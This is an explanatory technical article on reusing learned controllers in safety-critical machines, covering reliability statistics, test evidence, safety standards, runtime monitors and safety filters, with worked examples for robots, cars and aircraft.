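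Independence would greatly reduce the testing needed, which is much of its appeal. Showing directly, with 95 percent confidence, that two channels fail together less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million cases without a joint failure. If the channels are independent, testers only need to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, which takes about 3,700 cases per channel without a failure. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, in their most favourable scenario, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

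Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many cases as the direct test. For the pair above, the correlation has to be below about 0.001, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that establishing this takes roughly 3 million cases. Developers can reasonably expect different sensors to reduce joint failures, but they can't multiply the two failure rates without either that much data or another argument for independence.

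### One complex channel and one simple one

Such an argument exists for an unequal pair of systems. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) started from the shutdown systems of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim the code was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, but either system can shut the reactor down.

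The secondary channel's design might be simple enough to have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if a design fault will never cause it to fail critically. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so assessors assign a probability that it is imperfect.

Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on the next demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The pair survives if A works, and it also survives if B is perfect. That leaves one dangerous case, in which A fails and B is imperfect. Assume the worst about this case, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

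P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= *p*_A × *p*_B

Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands. It is valid here, even without knowing the correlation, because imperfection is a property of B as a whole rather than of a particular demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't make the next demand any harder for A.

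The argument treats *p*_A and *p*_B as known. In reality assessors estimate them, and one misunderstanding, perhaps about what the system has to do, could make both estimates too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability *C* for such common causes and assume that the pair then fails on every demand:

P(pair fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

They consider *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system. The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Making the complex channel ten times more reliable would lower it only to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because *C* would then account for nearly all of it.

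Such a common cause brought an Airbus A340 close to disaster in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The one in use was calculating the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the choice of computer and the discarded alarm to one flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health.

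A learned controller can serve as channel A, but hardly as channel B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) considers neural networks unlikely to be "possibly perfect", since people keep finding small input changes that fool them. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it might as well be perfect, but this extension relaxes the requirement for B only slightly.

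On a road, B has to detect an obstacle before it can brake. If B relies on a network to do that, it is no longer simple, and if it takes processed measurements from A, it can inherit A's errors. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident off Australia that was caused by a poor sensor-filtering algorithm with no diverse backup. Simple channels are better suited to tasks in which a direct measurement is enough, such as stopping a robot arm when it touches something, than to tasks that require recognising a child at a bus stop.

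Reuse affects every term in the bound. The rule that brakes fully 30 m before an obstacle at 20 m/s is simple enough for engineers to prove that it stops the car in time if the friction coefficient is at least 0.7. An assessor might reasonably put *p*_B at 0.01 for a test track that is always dry. On a public road where friction can drop to 0.35, the same rule is certainly imperfect, so *p*_B becomes 1. The bound then rises from two failures in 100,000 demands to about one in 1,000, which is no better than the learned channel alone. Even that figure depends on tests from the old deployment. Littlewood and Rushby accept test results as evidence for *p*_A only if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and tests on a dry track include no icy roads.

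## What can be checked before a controller is reused?

Engineers who move a controller need evidence about the new deployment. The easiest first step is to list the conditions the controller depends on, with their values, then measure the same conditions in the new deployment and compare.

### Comparing recorded assumptions with the new place

Every assumption on the list has to be one that could turn out to be false. Li and colleagues left statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nothing would count as violating them. For each assumption they kept, they recorded which guarantee depended on it and what would happen if it failed. An engineer can record the same information and use the consequences of failure to help decide what to check first.

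The survey's 14 tags can also serve as a checklist of assumptions people forget. They cover the states a system may start from, the limits of its motors and brakes, the kinds of fault that may occur, and the fixed tools its designers relied on, such as a simulator or a map of risky areas. These tools and similar prior information accounted for 10 percent of all tags assigned. An outdated risk map can invalidate a guarantee even if the model of the machine is accurate.

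Suppose a company wants to move a delivery robot from a warehouse to an outdoor yard. The values below are invented, but an engineer could measure all of them.

| Condition | Recorded for the warehouse | Measured in the yard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed | 0 to 2 m/s | 0 to 2 m/s | Matches |
| Friction coefficient | At least 0.6 | 0.3 when wet | Recalculate braking |
| Slope | Level | Up to 8% | Recalculate braking |
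| Light at the camera | 200 to 500 lux | 10 to 100,000 lux | Test the camera |
| Delay of remote stop commands | Under 50 ms | Up to 400 ms | Recalculate or improve the network |
| People nearby | Trained staff | Visiting drivers | Review speed and warnings |
| Rain on the laser scanner | Not recorded | Frequent | Test the scanner |

When its scanner detects an obstacle 1 m ahead, the robot brakes fully after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s it needs 0.54 m to stop on the warehouse floor. It needs 0.88 m on wet, level ground and 0.59 m on a dry downhill slope of 8 percent, so it stops in time in both cases. On the same slope when wet, it needs 1.13 m and hits the obstacle. Engineers would miss this if they checked each variable separately, so they also have to check the combinations that can occur together.

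The last row has no warehouse value to compare, because nobody recorded whether the scanner works in rain. Only a test can show whether it does. The table will also omit any condition that nobody has thought of, such as a network's reliance on tall kerbs.

### Proving limits on a network's output

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated region, while testing covers only a sample of those inputs. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 studies from 2011 to 2018. They explain that such a proof may be possible before operation if the weights stay fixed after training. A network that keeps learning needs checks while it runs.

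One simple method calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step of the network. Take a tiny network that sets a robot's speed. Its inputs are the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, in metres, and the current speed *v*, in metres per second:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − *v*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *v* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The output *y* is the new speed command. Suppose engineers want a limit on *y* whenever *d* is between 2 and 3 and *v* is between 1 and 2.

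1. The smallest value of *d* − *v* is 2 − 2 = 0 and the largest is 3 − 1 = 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2.
2. The smallest value of *v* − 1 is 0 and the largest is 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0 and 3.

This proves that the network never commands more than 3 m/s in the region, although the region contains infinitely many inputs. Within the region the formula simplifies to *y* = *d* − 1, so the command is actually always between 1 and 2 m/s. The calculated range is too wide because the method uses *v* = 1 to get the largest *h*₁ and *v* = 2 to get the largest *h*₂, and the robot can't travel at both speeds at once.

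If the safety requirement is a maximum of 2.5 m/s, this first calculation doesn't prove that the requirement holds, even though it does. Engineers can then split the region at *v* = 1.5 and repeat the calculation for each half. Both halves give a range from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, which proves the requirement.

Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 smaller regions, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs. Regions are also harder to define for images. An engineer can precisely define "every image that differs from this one by at most 1 percent in each pixel", but not "every image of a person in a yard".

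The proof also applies only within its region. In the open yard, the nearest obstacle may be 10 m away. At that distance and *v* = 2, the same network commands 8 + 1 = 9 m/s. This doesn't contradict the proof, because 10 m is outside the region it covers.

Inside the region, the proof covers only the number that the network produces, so it can be correct even when the model of the machine is wrong. If the yard robot has wheels 20 percent larger and its software still assumes the old ones, a command of 2.5 m/s moves it at 3 m/s. If its scanner reports 3 m when the obstacle is 2 m away, the command stays within the limit but is too fast for the real distance.

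None of the 83 studies that Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defining the test configuration precisely or on defending against common-cause failure. Research has advanced since 2018, but anyone relying on an existing proof still needs to know the exact network, scaling constants and input region it covers.

### Closed-loop tests with real components

A closed-loop test can reveal a wrong wheel size or a scanner that gives wrong readings even if nobody suspects the problem, which is why the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted the real units in such tests. For the yard robot, engineers could start by recording sensor data while a person drives it around. Playing the recording back through the controller takes little effort and shows whether the measurements fall within the expected ranges and whether the camera works in the available light.

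Playing back a recording to a controller can't show how its errors build up, because its commands don't change what happens next. Suppose a network steers 1 cm too far to the left at every step and never corrects itself. On a recording of a human driving the robot, it is always 1 cm off, because each new image comes from the human's path. If the network steers the robot itself, it is 50 cm off after 50 steps.

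Next, engineers connect the robot's own computer and, where possible, its sensors and motors to a simulated yard built from the recordings, so that the test includes the computer's actual delays. The simulator also relies on assumptions about how tyres slip or how rain scatters laser light, so engineers still need to drive the robot in the real yard, slowly at first and with someone ready to stop it.

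These tests can be hard to score. If a safety monitor stops the robot and no collision follows, the stop may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how assessors can use data recorded before an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They warn that the reconstruction depends on a model and may be inconclusive.

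Salako and Muhammad show why a count of failures isn't enough. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. They found that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A test log should therefore include the type of each failure, the software version and the conditions, such as "urban, day, dry". With those labels, the next user can pick out the runs that resemble the new deployment.

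### How many failure-free trials are enough?

However realistic the tests are, a small number of them can't show that dangerous failures are rare. Recall that if each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below *p* with confidence 1 − α, testers need enough trials to bring this probability down to α:

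(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(α) / *p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If each hour of operation counts as a trial, supporting a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours requires about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate those hours, and a hundred robots would need about three and a half years.

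The 95 percent figure means that a controller with a failure rate of *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. The probability that this controller meets the target need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what was known about the controller before the test.

The number of tests required is manageable for systems that rarely have to act. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers put Sizewell B's primary shutdown system through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The formula gives 99.3 percent confidence in that claim after 5,000 demands without a failure.

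IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows this calculation only if the mix of test cases matches the mix in operation, the tests are independent, and testers would detect any failure but have found none. Reuse usually breaks the first condition.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which supports a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Only six of those tests, or 0.2 percent, are of the rarest kind, but that kind makes up 10.2 percent of demands in the new deployment. At the same confidence level, six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 percent on such demands, which could alone produce an overall failure rate of 4 percent. For the same system in its new deployment, the old tests therefore support, at best, a bound 40 times higher than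 the original.

In this example, another 300 tests of the rare kind, a tenth of the original number, lower the bound to about 2.2 failures in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of each kind, or 1,500 in total, keeps the original claim valid if the share of any kind rises by up to 10 percentage points. A developer who expects to reuse a controller can therefore make its test record more useful by testing rare conditions more often than the first deployment requires.

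*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a program's reliability bounds for a new use by comparing how often each part of the code runs in the old and new uses. This comparison is informative for hand-written software, where a new use may run code that the old one rarely ran, but much less so for a neural network, which usually runs the same multiplications for every input.

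It is also doubtful that tests are independent of each other. If a robot crosses a dry yard 500 times in one afternoon, those crossings are unlikely to be 500 independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation, which assumes independence, with one for a sceptic who allows for dependence. Both give similar confidence at first. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence under the usual calculation approaches certainty, while the sceptic's peaks and then falls. A very long record without failures can mean either that the controller is reliable or that the tests repeated each other.

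When testers fix a fault after a failure, they also have to decide whether to restart the count from zero or keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure is more cautious. With one failure on record, the three million hours in the earlier calculation become about 4.7 million. If the failure came after one million hours, testers would need 3.7 million more, compared with three million if they restarted the count. In this simple version, though, keeping the record is stricter only when the failure comes in roughly the first 1.7 million hours.

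### How much does the old record count?

A controller considered for reuse often has a long clean record. That record seems worth using, but counting all of it can hide a problem, as Jiang and Yang's tests of landing controllers show.

A 2026 method tests a controller in up to 100 simulated landings and approves it if there is at least a 95 percent probability that its true success rate is 95 percent or more. One controller landed safely in 95.7 percent of tests, just above the target, but the probability that its true rate met the target was only 57 percent, so the method required more tests. Another landed safely in 99 percent of tests and could be approved, because the probability that its true rate met the target was 96 percent. The simulation was simplified and two-dimensional, and a controller that fails one landing in 20 would be far too dangerous for passengers, so the work is valuable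 for its method.

Jiang and Yang tie each approval to the conditions of its tests. Suppose a controller lands safely in 99 of 100 attempts at a calm airfield but in only 8 of 10 at a windy one. The windy landings alone give it about a 1.5 percent probability of meeting the target at the windy airfield. If engineers add the calm landings, the same formula gives 81 percent, which obscures the two failures in ten windy landings.

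*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to count the old record as partial evidence. It considers the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Without prior evidence, the formula above requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the developers are already 90 percent confident, from their design and safety checks, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles in City A are enough.

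The company then moves the unchanged car to City B. How many more miles the company needs depends on how confident it is that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A.

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1 percent adds 19 million miles because the method always uses the worst case that fits the stated beliefs, which here is a car that is extremely safe in City A but just misses the target in City B. More miles in City A can't rule this out. Beyond a certain point they even make it look more likely, because an extremely safe car best explains an extremely long clean record there.

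With 80 percent confidence, the company needs more miles in City B than it did in City A. This seems absurd, but the company has applied its strong belief in the design only to City A. If it could justify the same 90 percent confidence for City B directly, it would need 69 million miles there and could ignore the old record. The result depends heavily on beliefs that someone has to defend, which is hardest to do for a learned controller.

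Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of the total in winter and 9 percent in summer, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 failure-free situations from winter count as much as about 120 from summer, and more winter driving eventually adds almost nothing.

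An exchange rate of about eight to one applies to a move from a harder setting to an easier one. The delivery robot is moving from a level indoor floor to a wet slope, which is harder. Nobody could honestly claim that the yard is probably no worse than the warehouse, and without that belief the warehouse record doesn't count under these methods.

The company can instead build a new record gradually. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) examine the common practice of starting with a few machines and adding more if nothing goes wrong. They ask how likely a mishap is during the next period of operation, an easier question than whether the long-run rate is below one in a million.

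If engineers are 90 percent confident that a robot has no dangerous design fault, then after a period without a mishap they can be at least 94 percent confident that none will occur in the next five periods of the same length. The worst case is a moderately faulty robot, because a very faulty one would probably have failed already and a nearly faultless one will probably survive the next five periods too. With a fixed number of robots, two months without a mishap justify roughly this level of confidence for the next ten months. If the company adds robots at a constant rate, a year without a mishap justifies it for about another year and a half.

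The calculation requires the robot and the way it is used to stay the same, so the count of mishap-free operation restarts when the robot moves to the yard. A single mishap invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a simple, well-verified safety system in a factory or mine has a high probability of containing no dangerous fault, but they don't claim this for a car in city traffic. They also note that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket, though the people who launched it were confident in it.

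### What the rules ask of reused components

Safety standards have long allowed reuse, with conditions. In aviation, regulators accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as the main way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Its provisions on previously developed software cover moving the software to another aircraft and changing its code, processor or development tools. The applicant has to analyse what each change affects and repeat any verification that no longer holds. If a failure would be more dangerous on the new aircraft, the old verification may not have been rigorous enough, and the applicant has to add to it. Service history can count as evidence if the old and new uses are similar.

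For road vehicles, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 was still the baseline in August 2026, according to Salako and Muhammad. It allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", such as braking software for a car it doesn't yet know. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker has to check those assumptions before using the software. This closely matches the comparison in the robot table and has the same weakness, because the carmaker can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down.

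The other route is a "proven in use" argument, which relies on the component's record in service. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 requires a rate below one relevant incident per billion hours, at 70 percent confidence. According to the test-size formula, showing this takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident, which is feasible for a large car fleet but not for a few hundred robots.

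Schäbe and Braband (2015) state in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that a record of past use counts only if the old and new environments are similar and the operator has recorded every failure and all time in use. They add that a component usually counts as a different component once a bug in it is fixed. Frequent updates would therefore keep resetting a learned controller's record.

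They applied the argument to two earlier accidents. IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level. By the day before the Therac-25's first overdose, the machines had delivered perhaps 50,000 treatments, which is a sixth of the minimum even if each treatment counts as an hour. Ariane 4's 116 flights, at roughly an hour each, fall much further short, and Ariane 5's different trajectory would have ruled out the argument anyway.

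A large number of operating hours can also be weaker evidence than it seems. For its two highest safety integrity levels, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience, among other things. But a million hours without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. Those levels are meant for functions that fail far less often, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the design and its analysis.

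Rules for trained networks are newer and less settled. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when no part is faulty, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard requires. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building a safety argument.

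In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint document on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Until regulators accept such a document, applicants have to agree with them case by case on how to show that a trained network is safe.

None of the older frameworks shows how to give partial credit for a controller's past record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that "proven in use" and similar principles don't specify how much weight to give a belief that the new setting is no worse than the old one. They write that in practice assessors tend to accept the whole record or discard it.

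### Does revalidation cancel the benefit of reuse?

Reusing a controller saves a company the work of designing a new one and finding its early faults, even if it has to repeat every proof, test and hour of operation. A new controller would need all the same evidence. The saving may be small, however, because most of the cost of a safety-critical system can lie in producing that evidence.

Engineers also seldom need to repeat every check. If only the friction and slope have changed, they can recalculate braking without rechecking the battery software. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 well-chosen tests restored most of the evidential value that 3,000 tests had lost through the change of use. To limit rechecking in this way, engineers must know which evidence a change affects. They can often find out in hand-written software by tracing a variable through the code, but a different camera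 can alter every output of a trained network, so the team may be able to skip very little safely.

The objection is strongest for very rare failures in complicated surroundings. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale operation can provide enough data to remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale operation hard to justify. The paper proposes that developers deploy if they expect acceptable safety and can support that expectation with testing, sound engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from what happens on the road.

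Starting with a small fleet is reasonable in a new city, but it still exposes the public to part of the remaining risk. It limits how many people could be hurt if an assumption is wrong. It also means the error will probably take longer to find, since ten cars need a hundred times as long as a thousand to cover the same distance.

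## What can catch a broken assumption during operation?

Checks before launch can't cover everything, because tyres wear, loads change and rain falls on yards that were dry during testing. Engineers add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether stated conditions still hold. Some monitors only raise an alarm, while others change the controller's command or switch to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a safe action such as braking to a stop.

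### Range and consistency checks

The simplest monitor compares measurements with limits that engineers set in advance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one alongside a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The monitor rejected any image taken outside a standard approach, for example from more than 3 nautical miles away or with the aircraft rolled more than 10 degrees. The check used the aircraft's position and attitude instead of the image, so a camera fault could not affect it.

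A range check works only for conditions that someone measures. The runway network's operating domain also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records, so the check could not reject an image for being foggy.

Consistency checks compare measurements with each other or with physical limits. Suppose a car measures its speed at the wheels ten times a second. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, braking can slow the car by at most 0.7 m/s between readings. If the reading drops from 20 to 10 m/s in that time, the wheels are probably locking, and their speed no longer matches the car's. A range check would accept both values, because both are normal driving speeds.

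### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can write down limits for every pixel of a camera image, so engineers build detectors that learn what is usual from training data or normal operation and raise an alarm when new data differ too much from that.

Dario and colleagues tested two of these monitors on the runway network. One measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The other compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, gives the errors each monitor would have caught if it had rejected the same number of images at random.

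| Monitor | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct results rejected, % of all images | Errors caught by random rejection, % of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected so many images that chance would have done nearly as well. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance. (The position check has another purpose, which is to keep the network within its intended conditions.)

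The ranking reversed when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of them. The monitor of image properties rejected every image, while the monitor of internal values caught only 6 percent of the errors. But a medium level of one kind of blur hardly changed the image properties, so the monitor of those properties missed most of the resulting errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

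Detectors have done better on a robot's measurements of its own movement. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built one for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Fifty times a second, a network trained on normal simulated movement estimates what each reading should be and how much it usually varies. The detector raises an alarm if any single reading, or the average of all of them, is too improbable.

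The researchers ran the real robot 63 times with a deliberate problem, such as a push, an extra load or a delayed signal. The monitor detected the problem in 54 runs, and adding a simple range check raised the total to 56. Three older detectors each caught between 16 and 18. The new monitor raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

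A monitor can also read the internal values of the robot's controller. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a 2026 paper, the best monitor for a stove task caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. For a task with cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Each monitor raised one false alarm. Choosing the best of several monitors for each task probably inflates these results slightly.

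Detectors catch some broken assumptions more reliably than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated moon landing. Several reliably detected altered measurements, but delayed measurements and changes in how the craft responded to commands remained difficult to detect. A delayed reading can look normal because it was correct a moment earlier.

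A robot can also move smoothly while failing at its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one monitor for erratic behaviour and another for consistent behaviour that makes no progress. The second monitor is needed for cases such as a robot arm reaching steadily for a bottle's old position, which a check for erratic movement would miss.

### Fewer false alarms, later detection

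Detecting a small but lasting change takes time. One of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations:

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − ν − *k*)

Here *e* is the latest error, such as the gap between a car's predicted and measured speed, ν is the normal average error, and *k* is an allowance for noise. The detector raises an alarm when the total *g* reaches a threshold.

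Suppose the normal error is 0.1 m/s, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. If worn brakes raise the error to 0.25, each reading adds 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.1 to the total, and the alarm comes after ten readings. At ten readings a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time. Doubling the threshold would make false alarms rarer, but the car would travel 40 m before the alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) handles the same trade-off in driving by limiting the false alarm rate and then seeking the shortest delay.

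Calibrating a monitor can also hide a broken assumption. Munn and colleagues set their alarm thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot, which stopped constant differences between the robot and the simulation from causing alarms. This is useful if the differences are harmless, but if a reused controller has the wrong settings from its first day, calibrating the monitor in the new deployment makes the effects of those settings count as normal. Thresholds based on the simulation avoid this problem, and during installation the monitor revealed badly tuned wrist motors.

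Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee, for example on how often they raise false alarms. Li and colleagues point out that guarantees from conformal prediction, a common method, no longer hold if conditions differ from those in the calibration data. An engineer who moves a controller to a new setting therefore can't assume that its monitor's guarantee still applies.

### Safety filters and fallbacks

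A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces it if necessary. The filter in Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, calculates a safety margin for each obstacle:

*h* = distance to the obstacle − *mv*² / (2*F*)

The second term is the braking distance for a vehicle of mass *m*, approaching at speed *v*, with a maximum braking force *F*. The filter limits how quickly the margin can shrink. If the limit is 20 percent per step, a margin of 10 m must be at least 8 m after the next step. The filter leaves a command unchanged if it meets this condition and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

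The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998, uses a rule to switch between a capable but unverified controller and a certified fallback, instead of adjusting their commands. Engineers call the broader approach runtime assurance, which also includes filters.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 m away, and its learned controller fails to brake. The fallback brakes fully, which stops the car in about 29 m on a dry road. The car travels another 6 m during the 0.3 seconds that the switch and the brakes take to respond, so the fallback needs about 35 m in total. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 m.

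1. At 38 m, the car will still have 36 m left at the next check, so the learned controller stays in control.
2. At 36 m, waiting for the next check would leave only 34 m, so the monitor switches to the fallback.
3. The brakes take effect 30 m from the obstacle.
4. The car stops about 1 m short of it.

If the monitor switched 0.2 seconds later, the brakes would take effect at 26 m and the car would hit the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s (24 km/h), even though the fallback itself worked correctly. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a review of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that safeguards have to act before recovery becomes impossible. They add that changing a controller, monitor or fallback requires checking detection errors, delays and the ability to recover together.

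### When the filter's own assumptions fail

At half the grip, the fallback in this example would need 64 m to stop the car, so even switching to it at the start would have been too late. The switching rule relies on the same friction value as the fallback, so the monitor would still not switch until 36 m.

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens when a filter's values are out of date. They trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles, with a filter that assumed a braking force of 2 and a mass of 1, in the simulation's units. At a speed of 2, these values give a braking distance of 1. If the braking force falls to 0.5, the true distance rises to 4, but the filter still calculates 1.

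The researchers varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, with 500 runs for each setting. With the old values in the filter, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the values eliminated the collisions, even without retraining the learned controller. The corrected filter also intervened more often when the brakes were weak, because the vehicle needed more room.

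The update worked because the program read the new braking force and mass directly from the simulation. A garage can record a new set of brakes, but the filter gets no such update when brake pads wear down or rain starts. Engineers can instead design a filter for a range of values, but a range wide enough for every road would make the car drive very slowly, as with the following distances on ice.

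### Can engineers replace the learned controller freely?

Safety filters have an attractive promise for companies that update their networks often. If the filter prevents every unsafe command, the company could replace the network without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft, prove that this is possible under four main conditions:

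- The learned controller has no way to reach the motors or brakes except through the filter.
- Before each decision, the filter calculates a set of allowed commands, and every command in that set is safe in the machine's true state.
- The range of states that the machine might be in, as estimated from its sensors, is valid whatever the learned controller does.
- Engineers have certified a fallback that works from every state the machine can reach under the filter.

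If these conditions hold, up to small probabilities of error, the probability of a safety violation over *T* decisions is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε is the probability that the filter allows a command that isn't safe throughout that range, and η is the remaining risk in the certification. The learned controller doesn't appear in the formula, so a poor controller doesn't raise the limit on risk, though it makes the machine use its fallback more often.

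At ten decisions a second, a filter error ε of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6 percent in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a filter that calculates the allowed set with a fixed, non-random procedure, which makes every ε zero if the procedure is correct.

Testing proposed commands one at a time is not enough, because a learned controller can keep proposing commands until one passes. If a filter wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 40 percent after ten unsafe proposals and 92 percent after fifty. The filter also can't relax its rules when the learned controller reports high confidence, because a bad replacement controller could report high confidence in every command.

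The results of Wan and colleagues are compatible with those of Stolz and colleagues because the first team replaces the network on the same machine, whereas the second changes the machine and keeps the same filter. Someone who reuses a controller on another vehicle usually changes the machine, so the proof about replacing networks doesn't help until engineers have certified the filter and fallback for that vehicle.

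| Change | What engineers need to check again |
|---|---|
| New network, same machine and sensors | Monitors that read the network's internal values; the filter's argument stands if the four conditions hold |
| Weaker brakes, worn tyres or a heavier load | Filter, fallback and switching point |
| New camera or obstacle detector | The estimated range of states |
| Slower computer or connection | Time needed for detection and handover |

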